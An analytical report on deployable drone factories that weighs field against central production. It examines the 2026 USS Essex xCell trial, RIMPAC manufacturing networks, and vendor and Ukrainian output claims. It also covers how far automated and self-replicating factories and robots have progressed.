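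Other adaptations had little to do with the airframe. Electronic warfare caused an estimated 75% of battlefield drone losses by June 2024, and Russian forces responded with drones controlled through optical fibre, which are immune to jamming. A printer can make a holder for the spool of fibre, but the fibre and the electronics at both ends must come from elsewhere. A field factory that makes only frames will therefore usually need the same imports as everyone else to counter jamming.

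Militaries can also speed up design without moving production. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, places small engineering teams with front-line units. Lund and Obeng credit these teams' feedback with shortening development cycles by almost half when drone software needs an update. A central plant with printers could use the same feedback to change its drone frames, but with a field factory, the people who suggest a change can hold the result the same day.

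### Production that survives attacks on depots

Ukraine provides the best evidence that dispersed production can survive a war. According to Eaton and Thomas, it set up more than 200 hidden factories, and companies opened workshops in the trenches. Lund and Obeng, despite their interest in a central plant, accept that Russia can more easily destroy production concentrated in one place. They add that a network of small workshops has helped Ukraine make millions of drones.

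However, dispersing drone assembly among hidden workshops protects it from missiles without making it self-sufficient. Ukrainian drone makers still import components, particularly from China, and an enemy who cannot find 200 workshops may still be able to cut off the motors and chips they all need. Stockpiles delay the problem, which is why Eaton and Thomas want to store base materials in advance. Stockpiling finished parts would also help.

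The paper also argues that a container factory would be hard to find and not worth a missile, since a version for an Army brigade would cost about $200,000, less than any munition the enemy might fire at it. But the paper's own drone prices contradict the claim about cost. Four Black Phoenix drones are priced at $30,000, or $7,500 each, so an enemy with similar drones could use more than 20 of them to destroy one factory and still spend less than the factory cost.

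### One standard drone

The advantage in the spare-parts example comes from not knowing which part will fail. It disappears if a force knows that it will need 600 drones of one standard design. The force can load 600 finished drones, or it can load printers, people to run them, material for 600 frames, and the motors, batteries and electronics. The second option is worthwhile only if it saves space or money.

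Eaton and Thomas argue that the transport is manageable, using Ukraine's publicly stated loss rate of 10,000 drones a month. They estimate that one container holds raw material for 500 to 1,000 drones, and that a C-17, a large US transport aircraft, can carry eight containers. They conclude that 10 to 20 flights a month would be enough, but this is the number of containers, so they overstate the transport their own proposal needs. At eight containers per flight, two or three flights would be enough, though heavy containers might require more.

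The calculation does not show whether printing drones is better than shipping finished ones. A 20-foot container has a volume of about 33 cubic metres, or 33 to 66 litres per drone at the paper's packing rate. A small quadcopter in a 50 by 50 by 20 cm box takes up 50 litres, so a container could hold about as many finished quadcopters as could be printed from a container of raw material. A winged drone with a long span would not fit in such a box, so printing it, or simply removing its wings, would save space.

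Eaton and Thomas cite a precedent from the Second World War, when General Motors found that a cargo ship could carry 12 times as many trucks if workers took them apart first. The company then reassembled the trucks in plants overseas. The plant at Andimeshk in Iran employed 5,000 local people and turned out 2,500 vehicles a month. The parts still came from factories in America, so the example supports the simpler option of shipping drones as kits at least as well as it supports making parts abroad.

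Large production runs are also cheaper at a central plant. Lund and Obeng, citing earlier research, write that printing is cheaper for complicated shapes, designs that change often, and batches of fewer than about 500. Moulding requires an expensive mould, but each unit then costs much less, so it is cheaper for larger batches. Suppose a mould costs $20,000, a moulded frame $5 and a printed frame $45. The two methods cost the same for 500 frames, but for 10,000 frames, printing costs $450,000 and moulding $70,000.

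Printing on this scale would also be slow. The 1st Cavalry Division allows seven hours to print a frame, so making 10,000 a month would keep nearly 100 printers running day and night. Lund and Obeng cite a figure of more than 2.2 million drones a year for Ukraine's production, which is about 18 times that rate.

Their thesis is not a neutral comparison, because they analyse drone components partly to support the case for the central plant. Some of their evidence also comes from general manufacturing research. They conclude that airframes, propellers and motor assemblies are especially suitable for central production. The parts that are hard to obtain are battery cells, rare-earth magnets and specialised electronics. This is a problem for anyone who wants to print drones at the front, because a typical field printer makes the airframe, which is the easiest part to mass-produce elsewhere, and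 not the parts that are scarce.

The Pentagon is also buying finished weapons in containers. Ceder reports that the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 to acquire more than 10,000 containerised missiles over three years, beginning in 2027. A ship carrying these missiles needs no printer or feedstock, and its crew doesn't have to wait for them to be built.

Eaton and Thomas reply that field production would complement mass production. They expect Replicator, a Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones, to provide the quantity, while units in the field repair damaged drones and make versions for particular missions. Lund and Obeng also recommend a mixture, with central plants for standard subsystems and dispersed or stockpiled production for hard-to-obtain components.

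The case for a field factory is convincing when a force knows how many drones it will need but not which kind. Suppose it will need 600, and the enemy's defences will determine which of three designs works. To be certain of having enough of the right design, it would have to carry 1,800 finished drones. With a field factory, it could carry 600 sets of common motors and electronics and the feedstock for 600 frames. The saving depends on May's idea of sharing components across designs, and it shrinks if each design needs its own electronics.

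Central factories can offer some of this flexibility too. According to Lund and Obeng, the American company Anduril is developing standard drones with interchangeable payload bays, batteries and communication modules. A force could then carry 600 identical drones and a smaller stock of modules, and change a drone's role in the field without printing anything. But someone has to design each module in advance, so a field printer would still be useful for making a mount or release mechanism that nobody had planned for.

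## What have deployed factories produced so far?

In the summer of 2026, a factory aboard the American assault ship USS Essex made a dozen small drones and several unplanned parts. This was probably the best-documented trial of a deployable factory at sea, and its output was modest. Much larger figures come from Ukraine's fixed factories and from companies advertising what their containers could make. Nearly all the counts come from the firms that sell the equipment or the people who organised the trials.

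### Twelve drones aboard USS Essex

The Essex was sailing to Hawaii for Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a large multinational naval exercise. It carried Firestorm Labs' xCell, a production line that fills two 20-foot containers. The line has industrial polymer printers and semi-automated assembly stations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy 3D prints combat-ready drones and 1,000+ parts aboard aircraft carrier*, whose headline wrongly calls the ship an aircraft carrier.

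The printers, made by HP, use multi-jet fusion. The machine spreads a thin layer of nylon powder, deposits a liquid on the areas that should become solid, and heats the layer so that these areas melt together. It then repeats the process with the next layer. One run can produce dozens of small parts because many fit in the same bed of powder.

Firestorm Labs (2026) announced that the xCell had made more than 1,000 parts in two weeks aboard a ship, in waves of up to 12 feet (3.7 metres). Some were test pieces for checking how the printers performed on a moving ship, some were drone components, including those for 12 Squalls, and the rest were repair parts the crew had requested. The Squall is a quadcopter that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. It adapts existing drones from the company Orqa for 3D printing and can carry 5.5 pounds (2.5 kg) for about 20 miles, according to *The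 Navy's 3D-Printed Drones Could Be A Game Changer For Ships* (Griessel, 2026). Marines later flew the 12 Squalls as enemy aircraft during a three-day counter-drone exercise on Oahu.

The crew's requests were more varied. Army Apache helicopters were operating from a Navy deck with their rotors mounted, which Firestorm says they had never done before. The company designed a "droop stop" to make the blades less likely to strike the deck in heavy seas. It also developed a sailor's idea for an adapter that deflates life preservers with a vacuum, making three versions. It made more than 20 other items, including valve handwheels, a mount for a Starlink terminal, gauges for inspecting deck tie-downs and a non-conductive knife for bomb disposal.

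Firestorm prices an Apache's main rotor, which the droop stop protects, at $500,000. The trial doesn't show a saving of that size, because nobody has reported how likely a blade strike was without the droop stop. I still think these assorted parts are better evidence for having a factory at sea than the drones are, because the Navy could have loaded ready-made drones before the ship sailed.

### Under one drone a day

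The factory made 12 drones in 14 days, or 0.86 a day. Firestorm's chief executive, Dan Magy, told Magill (2026), in *A Drone Factory at Sea*, that his team spent 12 days aboard, which would make the rate one a day. Both rates are well below the roughly 50 drones a month that Air Force Times' *‘Infrastructure is the weapon’* (2026) gives for the xCell. At that rate, the factory would have finished 20 to 23 drones on the voyage.

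This comparison is slightly unfair to Firestorm because, according to Magy, the Navy had asked for only "a minor build" of drones and also wanted to see what else sailors and Marines would do with the equipment. The 12 Squalls are therefore not the most an xCell can make, but the voyage provides no evidence that it can make 50 a month.

The number of parts is even harder to interpret because the accounts disagree. Defense One's *Rough waters help firm demo ‘expeditionary manufacturing’ aboard warship* (2026) reports a company claim of "thousands" of unique parts, several times the figure in Firestorm's own announcement. Magill describes the 1,000 parts as drone components. If all 1,000 had gone into the 12 Squalls, each would have contained more than 80 printed pieces, which is a lot for a small quadcopter, so the total more likely includes many test pieces and spares.

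It is also unclear who made the Squalls. Firestorm says that it "printed and built" them and trained soldiers, sailors and Marines to print, assemble and fly them. Ceder says that service members assembled the drones. Both may be right, since trainees could have worked beside the company's staff. Nobody has published the hours that each group worked, which would help a navy considering a purchase judge whether its own sailors could run the factory without the company's experts.

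Firestorm gave no figure for failed prints or rejected parts, and 12 drones are too few to establish a defect rate. Even if all 12 had flown without a fault, that result would be compatible with a defect rate of roughly one in five. If a fraction *p* of drones made this way were defective, the chance of getting 12 good ones in a row would be (1 − *p*)^12, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.22.

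The company also did not say how much of each Squall, by weight or cost, was brought aboard ready-made. It said production took place without resupply from shore, but for a two-week trip that only requires loading enough motors, batteries and electronics at the start. A longer deployment would be a much harder test of the stocks, the machines and the crew.

In April 2026, before the voyage, Air Force Times wrote that no company had demonstrated sustained production outside a controlled environment. A rolling ship is not a controlled environment, but two weeks is a short test for a ship that may spend months at sea. TechRadar's *3D-printed drones built on a US Navy ship for the first time* also cautions that the trial did not show how reliably the system could keep producing during long operations.

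Outside reports offer some confirmation that the factory worked. A Defense One reporter toured the xCell and saw printed parts, including droop stops. The Naval Postgraduate School, which organised the exercise's manufacturing programme, also reported in *Largest Advanced Manufacturing Demonstration in Department of War History Set for RIMPAC* that participants had made some drones aboard ships on the way to Hawaii. Neither report independently verifies the total number of parts.

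### Earlier printing at sea

Sailors printed a drone aboard the same ship in December 2014, more than 11 years earlier, so TechRadar's headline claim that this was the first time is wrong. Firestorm itself claims only the first maritime demonstration of the xCell.

In the earlier trial, described in Williams's *US Navy 3D printing custom drones its ships*, engineers ashore designed a small quadcopter to meet the sailors' requirements and emailed the design file to the Essex over a satellite link. The sailors printed the plastic parts on a machine the ship carried for making surgical tools, then added motors, a radio, a controller and a GPS unit from supplies already on board. The drone carried a camera and sent live video to a sailor's headset, for use in anti-piracy work. *Navy Hosts 3-D Print-a-thon* (Sanchez, 2017) reports that a Navy engineer was still showing the drone to visitors in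 2017.

Alan Jaeger, a researcher on the project, suggested that ships could carry kits of common electronics and print different drone bodies for different missions. Most of the problems arose after printing. Light winds buffeted the small drone, and the team had to work out how to launch and recover it among other aircraft and cope with interference from the ship's radar.

The Royal Navy ran a similar test in July 2015. MIT Technology Review's *British Navy Warship Tests a 3-D Printed Drone at Sea* (2015) reports that a three-kilogram aircraft left HMS Mersey by catapult, flew autonomously between programmed waypoints for five minutes, and landed on a pebble beach under a pilot's control. Its makers had printed it ashore and only the assembly took place on the ship, so the test did not demonstrate manufacturing at sea.

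The US Navy later tested printers for repair work. At RIMPAC 2022, the Essex became the first ship to take part in tests of a newly installed printer while under way, according to the Naval Postgraduate School (2022). Two years later, a team from the school's manufacturing consortium made and installed a stainless-steel bushing for a reverse-osmosis pump aboard USS Somerset. On the 2026 voyage, a production line built a dozen drones of one design, compared with the single quadcopter that sailors built in 2014.

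### 2,741 requests for parts

Firestorm's factory was part of a much larger experiment for RIMPAC 2026, in which the Naval Postgraduate School and its nonprofit partner FLEETWERX linked more than 50 sites through a secure cloud network. Some sites were ships in the exercise, but many were bases, depots, universities and businesses in the United States, which made parts to order and sent them by commercial delivery.

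Morgan Bower, the director of FLEETWERX, says in Breaking Defense's *RIMPAC exercise tests 3D-printed parts for potential Pacific war* (2026) that the network received 2,741 requests over two weeks and produced about 75 different parts. Bower acknowledged that the network could meet only a fraction of the demand, but these figures don't give a success rate, because the 75 are designs, several requests may have been for the same design, and printers and milling machines could not make some of the items. Batteries and circuit boards, for example, were in high demand but impractical to print.

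The network's successes included heavy-duty clamps that hold fuel hoses in place when one ship refuels another. Getting a price through the normal supply system was expected to take about two months, but within days the network had produced clamps with an anti-corrosion coating that passed inspection. A count of parts that passed inspection can include failures, however. A titanium part for a helicopter's hydraulic system passed inspection and preliminary tests but developed a slight leak during preflight checks, and the team had to make another.

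The metal printers also needed a lot of argon. They weld powder with a laser, and operators fill the chamber with argon because oxygen causes holes and bad welds. Bower said the argon bottles took up about 7,000 square feet (650 square metres) of storage space aboard ship. That is the floor area of more than 40 twenty-foot containers. The printers are meant to relieve the supply system, but comparisons between a ship's spare parts and its printing materials could easily overlook the argon.

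Aboard the Essex, engineers tested nitrogen as a substitute because a small device can extract it from the air. Nitrogen causes more defects, but Bower considers it good enough for many parts. The organisers also planned to make metal powder aboard a Canadian ship and print with it at sea. If that works reliably, ships with suitable metal could make some of their feedstock instead of having it delivered.

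To help handle the large number of requests, FLEETWERX tried two chatbots, one trained on Navy rules and technical standards and the other on the capabilities of different machines. Bower estimated that together they supplied "about 70 percent of the answer" on which tool should make which part, and human experts made the final decision. Bower wants to reach 95%, at which point the network could match most jobs to machines with little human involvement.

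Naval Postgraduate School's *CAMRE, FLEETWERX Conduct First-of-Its-Kind Digitally Crewed Surface Vessel Resupply During RIMPAC 2026* describes how Marines made replacement parts aboard a ship and a remotely operated boat delivered them to a Navy vessel. The boat then carried drone components towards an Army laboratory on Oahu, where soldiers and Marines assembled the drones before testing them at a range. The sequence took less than 24 hours.

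A photograph caption in U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USS Essex receives parts via digitally crewed surface vessel in Pacific Ocean* (2026) describes the boat's cargo on 7 July as parts for the 3D printer aboard the Essex. The caption doesn't identify the printer, which may not have been Firestorm's. Either way, a printer intended to reduce deliveries needed delivered parts within weeks of the ship's arrival.

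The Canadian supply ship MV Asterix hosted a separate trial with the Australian printer maker SPEE3D. Its machines use cold spray, which fires metal powder at a surface so fast that the grains stick on impact. This avoids laser welding and the argon chamber used with it. *More RIMPAC Expeditionary AM* reports that SPEE3D's machines produced eight parts at sea and 24 ashore, and that 29 of the 32 went on to final processing.

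That is about 9%, the closest thing to a published reject rate from the exercise. But the company supplied the figure, and a part that reaches final processing can still fail inspection or, like the titanium one, leak after installation. At the previous RIMPAC, in 2024, SPEE3D made 11 parts, all on shore.

### Orders, depots and workshops

The Pentagon bought xCells before the Essex results were available. On 8 May 2026 Firestorm received a $30 million award from a programme that pays for technologies ready to enter service. Army Recognition's *US Advances Distributed Indo-Pacific Drone Warfare with Firestorm xCell Microfactories Producing Tempest* reports that the award covers five factories, more than 200 of the company's Tempest drones, and training for an undisclosed customer in the Indo-Pacific. The government had reportedly committed about $26 million of that, and deliveries had begun.

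The Tempest is larger than the Squall, with a stated range of about 400 miles and a payload of 10 pounds. The customer is buying 200 of them along with the factories, so it will have drones to fly before its own operators have made any. The order shows that somebody in the Pentagon considers the xCell worth paying for, but not how many drones the five factories will produce. Monthly output and failure figures from a customer would be more useful evidence than another contract.

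*Firestorm Labs drone 3D printing cell tested at Naval Postgraduate School* mentions Firestorm's five-year, $100 million Air Force contract to develop printed drones, and a field trial in California in which the factory ran on a mobile battery-powered generator. Magy told Magill that the company had also sold xCells to several branches of the armed forces, the US Border Patrol and California's state fire agency. He wants to shrink the equipment to a single container so that it fits on smaller ships.

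The US Army is turning to permanent plants for larger quantities, including Rock Island Arsenal. *RIA-JMTC leads the charge in 3D-printed drone production* (Swank, 2025) reports that by May 2025 the arsenal had printed drones designed with the 101st Airborne Division and the 2nd Cavalry Regiment. Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania was to install the electronics and sensors. The arsenal was still evaluating designs, and the article gives no total for the drones the arsenal had made.

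In August 2026, *Tobyhanna Army Depot enters first-of-its-kind arrangement for rapid sUAS component production* (Grant, 2026) described an agreement that lets the drone company Darkhive rent space and use equipment at Tobyhanna. Under the deal, the depot can also make parts and finished products for the government. Photographs with the announcement show the depot's first drone shipment, but again no quantity is given. The depot is in Pennsylvania, away from waves and enemy fire, so its output will be weak evidence of how a container would perform near the front.

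The Marine Corps' XFab workshop has metal printers and machine tools, so it is more useful for replacing a broken metal fitting than for making identical drones, as the xCell's line does. Of the items made on the Essex, the valve handwheels and droop stop are closer to XFab's work than the Squalls are.

### Ukraine's factories and their portable imitators

Ukraine manufactures on a much larger scale. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in March 2026 that the country was producing roughly 1,000 interceptor drones a day, according to Air Force Times. Hundreds of approved manufacturers make these cheap drones, which chase and destroy attacking ones. Zelenskyy said Ukraine could double this output if it had the money.

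*Ukraine's interceptor drone makers look at exports to the Gulf*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a visit to a secret factory belonging to SkyFall, one of the largest drone producers. Long rows of 3D printers made plastic components, but halls of workers still did the soldering and assembly.

SkyFall estimates that it could make up to 50,000 interceptors a month, which is hard to reconcile with the national figures. Doubling 1,000 a day would give about 60,000 a month for the whole country, leaving only 10,000 for all the other manufacturers. One of the estimates may be too imprecise, or the two may be based on different definitions of capacity. Both men were also speaking while Ukraine was seeking foreign buyers and money for its drones. The reporters' visit confirms that SkyFall has a big factory, but not the monthly total.

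Factories like SkyFall's are large, fixed sites. Several companies outside Ukraine now offer similar production lines in a container or trailer. The best known is Sensofusion, a Finnish firm, whose Tactical Drone Factory costs $2.4 million. The company says a crew of three can make up to 50 interceptors a day in a 20-foot container, for less than $580 each.

Sensofusion's claimed rate of 50 drones a day is about 50 times the rate aboard the Essex and 30 times the 50 a month that Air Force Times gives for the xCell. Replacing Ukraine's stated losses of 10,000 drones a month would take 200 xCells, or seven of Sensofusion's containers if its claim is right.

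An output of 50 drones a day looks possible in the best case, with little room for failed prints or tired workers. If an interceptor frame took seven hours to print, as the 1st Cavalry Division's frames do, 50 a day would require 15 printers running nonstop. A company photograph shows stacked printers, so a container might hold that many. Labour is a tighter limit, because three people each working a 12-hour shift would have 43 minutes per drone. Mobility Engineering's *A Shipping Container That Builds 50 Interceptor Drones a Day* explains that people must install the electronics and motors and do final checks. They would also have to remove finished parts, refill the printers and deal with breakdowns.

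Another reason for caution is that Sensofusion published the 50-a-day figure before customers could have tested it. The figure appeared in the headline of the company's 16 March announcement (Sensofusion, 2026). Two months later, the company was still preparing to launch the product and expected to start shipping by the end of June, according to Washington Examiner's *Finnish firm launching three-man drone factories for rapid, remote production* (2026). The company's speed figures also differ. It advertises interceptors built to reach 310 mph, but its product description lists flights above 220 mph for the current generation.

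The package is supposed to include materials for 2,000 drones, enough for 40 days at the full rate. At $580 per drone, the materials would account for up to $1.16 million of the $2.4 million price, if that price includes them. The rest would pay for the factory and for a radio system that detects hostile drones and guides the interceptors towards them. The owner would then need more supplies, which Sensofusion offers AI-powered software to help procure.

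Per Se Systems, a French company, builds drone factories on trailers and advertises a rate of up to ten drones an hour. Its stated "19 hours of autonomous operation" appears to refer to the generator's running time, not unattended operation. At the full rate, a factory could make 190 drones in that time if it had enough components. Twelve French Army regiments have reportedly tested the system in the field, which puts it ahead of Sensofusion in military trials, but the report of those tests gives no total for their output.

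Buyers have already found that they need more than a production line. Zelenskyy complained that some Ukrainian firms had built interceptor factories abroad without state approval, and that their customers had received drones without explosives or the expertise to use them. Five European members of NATO, including Britain, France and Germany, have started a joint programme called LEAP to draw on Ukrainian experience. It aims to develop a cheap interceptor within a year, which is a separate task from building a factory that can move with an army.

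### Output compared

The trials and claims below come from the United States, its allies and Ukraine, so they don't show how far China or Russia has progressed. Companies' advertised production rates are not directly comparable with what crews made during trials.

| Case | Output | People doing the work | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Essex, 2014 | One quadcopter | Sailors, with designers ashore | Researcher on the project, in Williams |
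| HMS Mersey, 2015 | One drone, printed ashore and assembled aboard | Not reported | MIT Technology Review |
| xCell aboard USS Essex, 2026 | 12 drones and more than 1,000 parts in about two weeks | Company staff and service members | Firestorm Labs |
| RIMPAC network, 2026 | About 75 different parts in two weeks | Staff at more than 50 sites | Organiser, in Breaking Defense |
| SPEE3D at RIMPAC, 2026 | Eight metal parts aboard MV Asterix and 24 ashore | Company, US and Canadian personnel | Company, in *More RIMPAC Expeditionary AM, This Time With SPEE3D* |
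| Rock Island Arsenal, by May 2025 | Drones for two Army units, number not given | Arsenal workers | Swank |
| xCell, stated rate | About 50 drones a month | Not reported | Air Force Times |
| Sensofusion container | Up to 50 drones a day (claimed) | Three people | Company, in Air Force Times |
| Per Se Systems trailer | Up to ten drones an hour (claimed) | Not reported | Air Force Times |
| SkyFall's fixed factory | Up to 50,000 drones a month (claimed capacity) | Halls of assembly workers | Company, in The Straits Times |
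| All Ukrainian interceptor makers | About 1,000 drones a day | Hundreds of manufacturers | President Zelenskyy, in Air Force Times |

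## How close are these systems to copying themselves?

Deployed factories are a long way from copying themselves. People still finish, assemble and test what the printers make, and a container factory can make very little of its own equipment. The lack of automation is the smaller obstacle, because machines already do some steps unattended and software is taking over parts of others.

### The work that people still do

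Design depends on people because somebody has to notice what is needed. A sailor aboard the Essex, for example, thought of the adapter for deflating life preservers. Software is better at preparing a finished design for the printer. 3D ADEPT Media's *How do AM software providers adapt their solutions* describes AI agents that can do this autonomously, though the claim comes from a company that sells them.

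Scheduling is partly automated. Before RIMPAC 2026, COTS Journal's *FLEETWERX, NPS CAMRE, and Industry Partners to Demonstrate Historic Advanced Manufacturing Operations* announced that AI tools would help decide where to make each part. Human experts still made the final decisions during the exercise.

A printer runs for hours without help, but someone usually has to fill it, start it and empty it. A $1 million award from the US National Science Foundation shows that these chores were still a research problem in 2021. The project aimed to automate refilling and placing build plates for a group of printing and assembly robots, and was due to end in August 2026. Its first intended use was making moulds for precast concrete. The award's description does not include results.

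*Autonomous additive manufacturing system (AAMS)*, by Shang at the University of Toronto, also describes a metal printer that predicts defects and adjusts its settings during the build to prevent them. This automates some of the inspection. Wohlers Associates' *AI and the Path Toward Autonomous Manufacturing* lists inspection and measurement among the near-term uses of AI, in an industry that is still moving from pilot projects to reliable production. Armies also need someone to certify that a part is safe, which means taking responsibility for the part as well as measuring it.

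Finishing, assembly and flight testing have changed least. The soldiers and engineers who printed a lock handle in Tennessee also had to heat-treat and machine it. People assembled the drones aboard the Essex and at the Army laboratory on Oahu.

According to the 1st Cavalry Division's figures, printing takes up 93% of the time needed to make a drone, but most of the human work is in the half hour soldiers spend fitting the batteries and sensors. At 10,000 drones a month, this fitting would take 5,000 hours, or full-time work for about 31 people, even with faster printers.

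### A plan for factories without operators

In April 2025, Defense One's *Could this breakthrough in robot manufacturing reshape warfare?* described a plan to automate the whole chain. The plan comes from *New Era Towards Autonomous Additive Manufacturing*, a paper by engineers at two American universities, the National University of Singapore and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They argue that factories use AI tools piecemeal and lack a controller that makes decisions for the entire process. Their proposed software has four layers:

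- The knowledge layer collects data from sensors, simulations and earlier jobs.
- The generative solution layer uses language models and databases of linked facts to work out possible solutions.
- The operational layer runs the printers, robots and other machines.
- The cognitive layer contains AI agents that choose which of the available skills to use, check the outcome and learn from it.

If a part started to warp during printing, sensors would record the change in the knowledge layer, and the generative solution layer might generate options such as a slower speed or a hotter plate. An agent in the cognitive layer would choose one, the operational layer would apply it, and the agent would use the result the next time a part warped.

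Bingbing Li, one of the engineers, told Defense One that the team hopes to reduce human operation "down to or close to zero". He still expects experts to supervise the robots and help them develop and validate responses to unexpected events. The article also describes a hypothetical case in which a soldier scans a broken part and the system redesigns and prints a replacement.

The paper reviews existing research and proposes a framework, but it does not report on a working factory. Li was discussing a defence project that could have begun in May 2025 if it received final approval. That project appears to have no published results, and the 2026 field trials still relied on people for assembly.

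A factory without operators would need every step to be very reliable. If each of seven steps works unaided 95% of the time, only 70% of drones get through all seven. At 50 drones a day, a person would have to deal with 15. Raising each step's reliability to 99% would reduce that to three or four a day, which one supervisor could probably manage, but the factory still couldn't run unattended.

Automation would also increase the need for some imports. A factory that replaced its workers with robots would need more sensors and actuators, the devices that make a robot move, and Defense One points out that China leads the market in both.

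### What a container can make of a drone

The xCell prints a nylon composite. Nylon cannot store electricity or process a radio signal, so every Squall needed parts from elsewhere. Defense One (2026) reports that Duane Blank, Firestorm's field operations manager, said the xCell works for "everything within the entire spectrum of warfare", from prosthetics to drones. That is a fair description of the range of shapes it can produce.

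Firestorm has not published what share of a Squall it prints. The table uses an illustrative one-kilogram quadcopter to show how the share would rise if a factory became able to make one group of components after another.

| Components | Mass | Share of the drone made on site |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, mounts and propellers | 300 g | 30% |
| Battery | 350 g | 65% |
| Motors | 200 g | 85% |
| Wiring and screws | 50 g | 90% |
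| Flight controller, radio and camera | 100 g | 100% |

A polymer printer can make the first group. Printed batteries may eventually add the second, but the last 100 grams include the microchips.

### What it can make of itself

A factory could make entire drones without being able to make any part of a printer, so its closure (the share of its own parts it can make) has to be measured separately. There appears to be no published measurement of closure for the xCell or any similar container factory.

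These systems can probably make only a very small share of their own parts. During RIMPAC, the Essex needed a delivery of parts for a 3D printer. The xCell's printers need heaters, devices to deposit liquid, motors and control electronics. Nylon would work for covers, ducts and some brackets, but not for parts next to the heaters, because the heaters have to melt nylon. If these nylon parts made up 300 kg of a 10-tonne factory, its closure (the share of its own mass it could make) would be 3%, and each copy would need 9.7 tonnes of imports. Ships that brought 30 tonnes a year could supply the parts for three copies, or deliver three finished factories instead.

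Metalworking would bring these systems closer to copying themselves. Stars and Stripes (2026), citing the Navy, reports that during RIMPAC 2026 a US aircraft carrier for the first time carried a containerised factory able to produce metal components. A factory with metal printers and machine tools could make some of its own shafts, gears and frames. However, it would then also need to reproduce the lasers, pumps and cutting tools that make those parts. NASA's lunar team was troubled by the same growing list of parts.

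### Waste as feedstock

Harden-Ploeger bases his recycling proposal partly on Precious Plastic, a civilian programme whose cheap machines turn bottles and packaging into printer filament. He says Navy and Marine teams have tested similar equipment on ships and at forward bases, but he doesn't say how much waste they recovered or how strong the resulting parts were.

Soldiers may discard enough plastic that quantity is not the main problem. If 100 soldiers each throw away four 20-gram bottles a day, they produce 8 kg of plastic daily, enough for 26 of the 300-gram frames in the example before any losses. Those 26 quadcopters would also need 104 motors. The plastic's quality is harder to judge, because waste plastic varies and a printed frame has to survive flight. The xCell could not use the filament, because its printers take nylon powder.

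The plan to make metal powder aboard a Canadian ship at RIMPAC gives no recovery rate either. Recycling would not raise a factory's closure, whatever the material, because it would not let the factory make any part it couldn't already make.

### Printed motors and electronics

By 2017 Ellery's laboratory had printed motor cores from plastic filled with iron particles and was testing them in direct-current motors. It had also built a flat "pancake" motor with a printed support and with coils made by a light-based process, like the one used for circuit boards, instead of wound wire. The next step was to combine the printed cores and coils in the first fully printed motor, and then to reduce the manual assembly.

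Ellery expected his printed motors to perform worse than ordinary ones, at least initially. This matters more for a drone, which must lift its own motors, than for a factory, where a printer with weak motors might only run more slowly. Printed motors could therefore help a factory copy itself before they are good enough for the weapons it makes.

Ellery had not yet printed any electronics. He proposed using vacuum tubes instead of microchips, which need only materials such as glass, nickel and tungsten. Tubes are bulky, so a computer built from them would have to be simple. His laboratory had shown that a circuit of just two artificial neurons could steer a small rover around obstacles.

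Ellery estimated that it would take six years, until 2023, to build a working prototype similar to the RepRap printer but able to make the parts that the RepRap cannot. The robots that MIT demonstrated in 2024 still used motors and microcontrollers (small computers on a chip) from outside suppliers.

### MIT's robots that assemble robots

Engineers at MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms build robots and structures from the same kit of blocks. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes a basic block about 10 cm across that weighs 65 grams. Its six faces are circuit boards, with magnets to hold neighbouring blocks and spring contacts to pass power and data between them. Adding joints, grippers and a battery block produces a robot that moves like an inchworm and carries other blocks.

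A central computer can assign each robot to extend the structure, build another robot of the same size or build a larger one. The choice matters because a lone robot becomes very slow on big jobs. To build a solid cube, it must place a number of blocks that grows with the third power of the side length, and it must carry each block a distance that also grows with the side. The total time therefore grows with the fourth power:

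T ∝ L³ × L = L⁴

Doubling the side of a structure multiplies the time robots take to build it by 16. If the robots first copy themselves, so that their number grows in proportion to the side, doubling the side multiplies the time by eight. If they also build larger robots to carry larger loads, the factor falls to four.

These gains and the copying both come from calculation and simulation. Gershenfeld, who directs the centre, said in MIT News' *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures* that the robots were "almost — but not quite" able to make another that walks away. He thought a fully autonomous system was still years off. The robots also started with many ready-made parts. The team bought the motors, ordered the circuit boards from a manufacturer, and used laboratory machines to cut and print other pieces. NASA, the US Army Research Laboratory and the centre's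 consortia paid for the work.

Two years later, the MIT engineers did it in hardware. Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld explain in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* that the earlier robots could not reproduce because their magnetic joints were too weak. The engineers replaced the magnetic joints with solder that melts at a low temperature. Small resistors heat the solder, which joins the modules as it cools.

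One robot used this method to assemble a second from eight modules. Each joint took about six minutes, so seven joints would take about 42 minutes, not counting the time to move the modules. When the builder could no longer reach the next position, the unfinished robot moved itself into reach. The two robots then worked together on a small beam that could support one of them.

People fed in the modules by hand, and the new robot needed a wired power connection during assembly. In a separate walking test, Smith and colleagues recorded a failure rate of 7.1%, mainly because the robot could not detect when a step had gone wrong. If that is the rate per step, a robot has slightly less than an even chance of taking ten steps without a failure.

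This is the laboratory machine that comes closest to copying itself. But the first robot did only the last stage of the work, stacking eight finished modules, and could not make any of them.

### Columbia's growing robots

Engineers at Columbia University have made robots that enlarge themselves. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots made of motorised bars that extend from 28 to 43 cm and have a magnet at each end. Each bar weighs 280 grams and contains its own motors, batteries and microcontroller.

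In the main experiment, six separate bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined into one flat shape. The shape crawled over a ledge and folded against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster downhill.

A person at a keyboard controlled the bars throughout. The difficult fold took 37 attempts, during which the engineers adjusted the obstacle and the carpet while the operator learned the controls. In a later test, a finished robot helped a flat set of bars form a tetrahedron by lifting the bars through a slot. After 61 trials of different arrangements, the final arrangement worked in three out of ten attempts.

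Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the bars received random commands. The flat six-bar shape appeared in 44.3% of the runs, but the tetrahedron never did. They argue that it would appear eventually, so the bars could grow even under random commands. This is possible, but with no tetrahedron in 2,000 runs, the chance is probably below about 0.15% per run and could be far lower.

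The robot received every bar complete, so it can grow only as long as people keep making bars for it. The materials for each bar cost more than $200. A repair test may be more useful to an army. In that test, a robot released a bar that stood in for one with a dead battery and replaced it with another. The NSF and DARPA funded the project.

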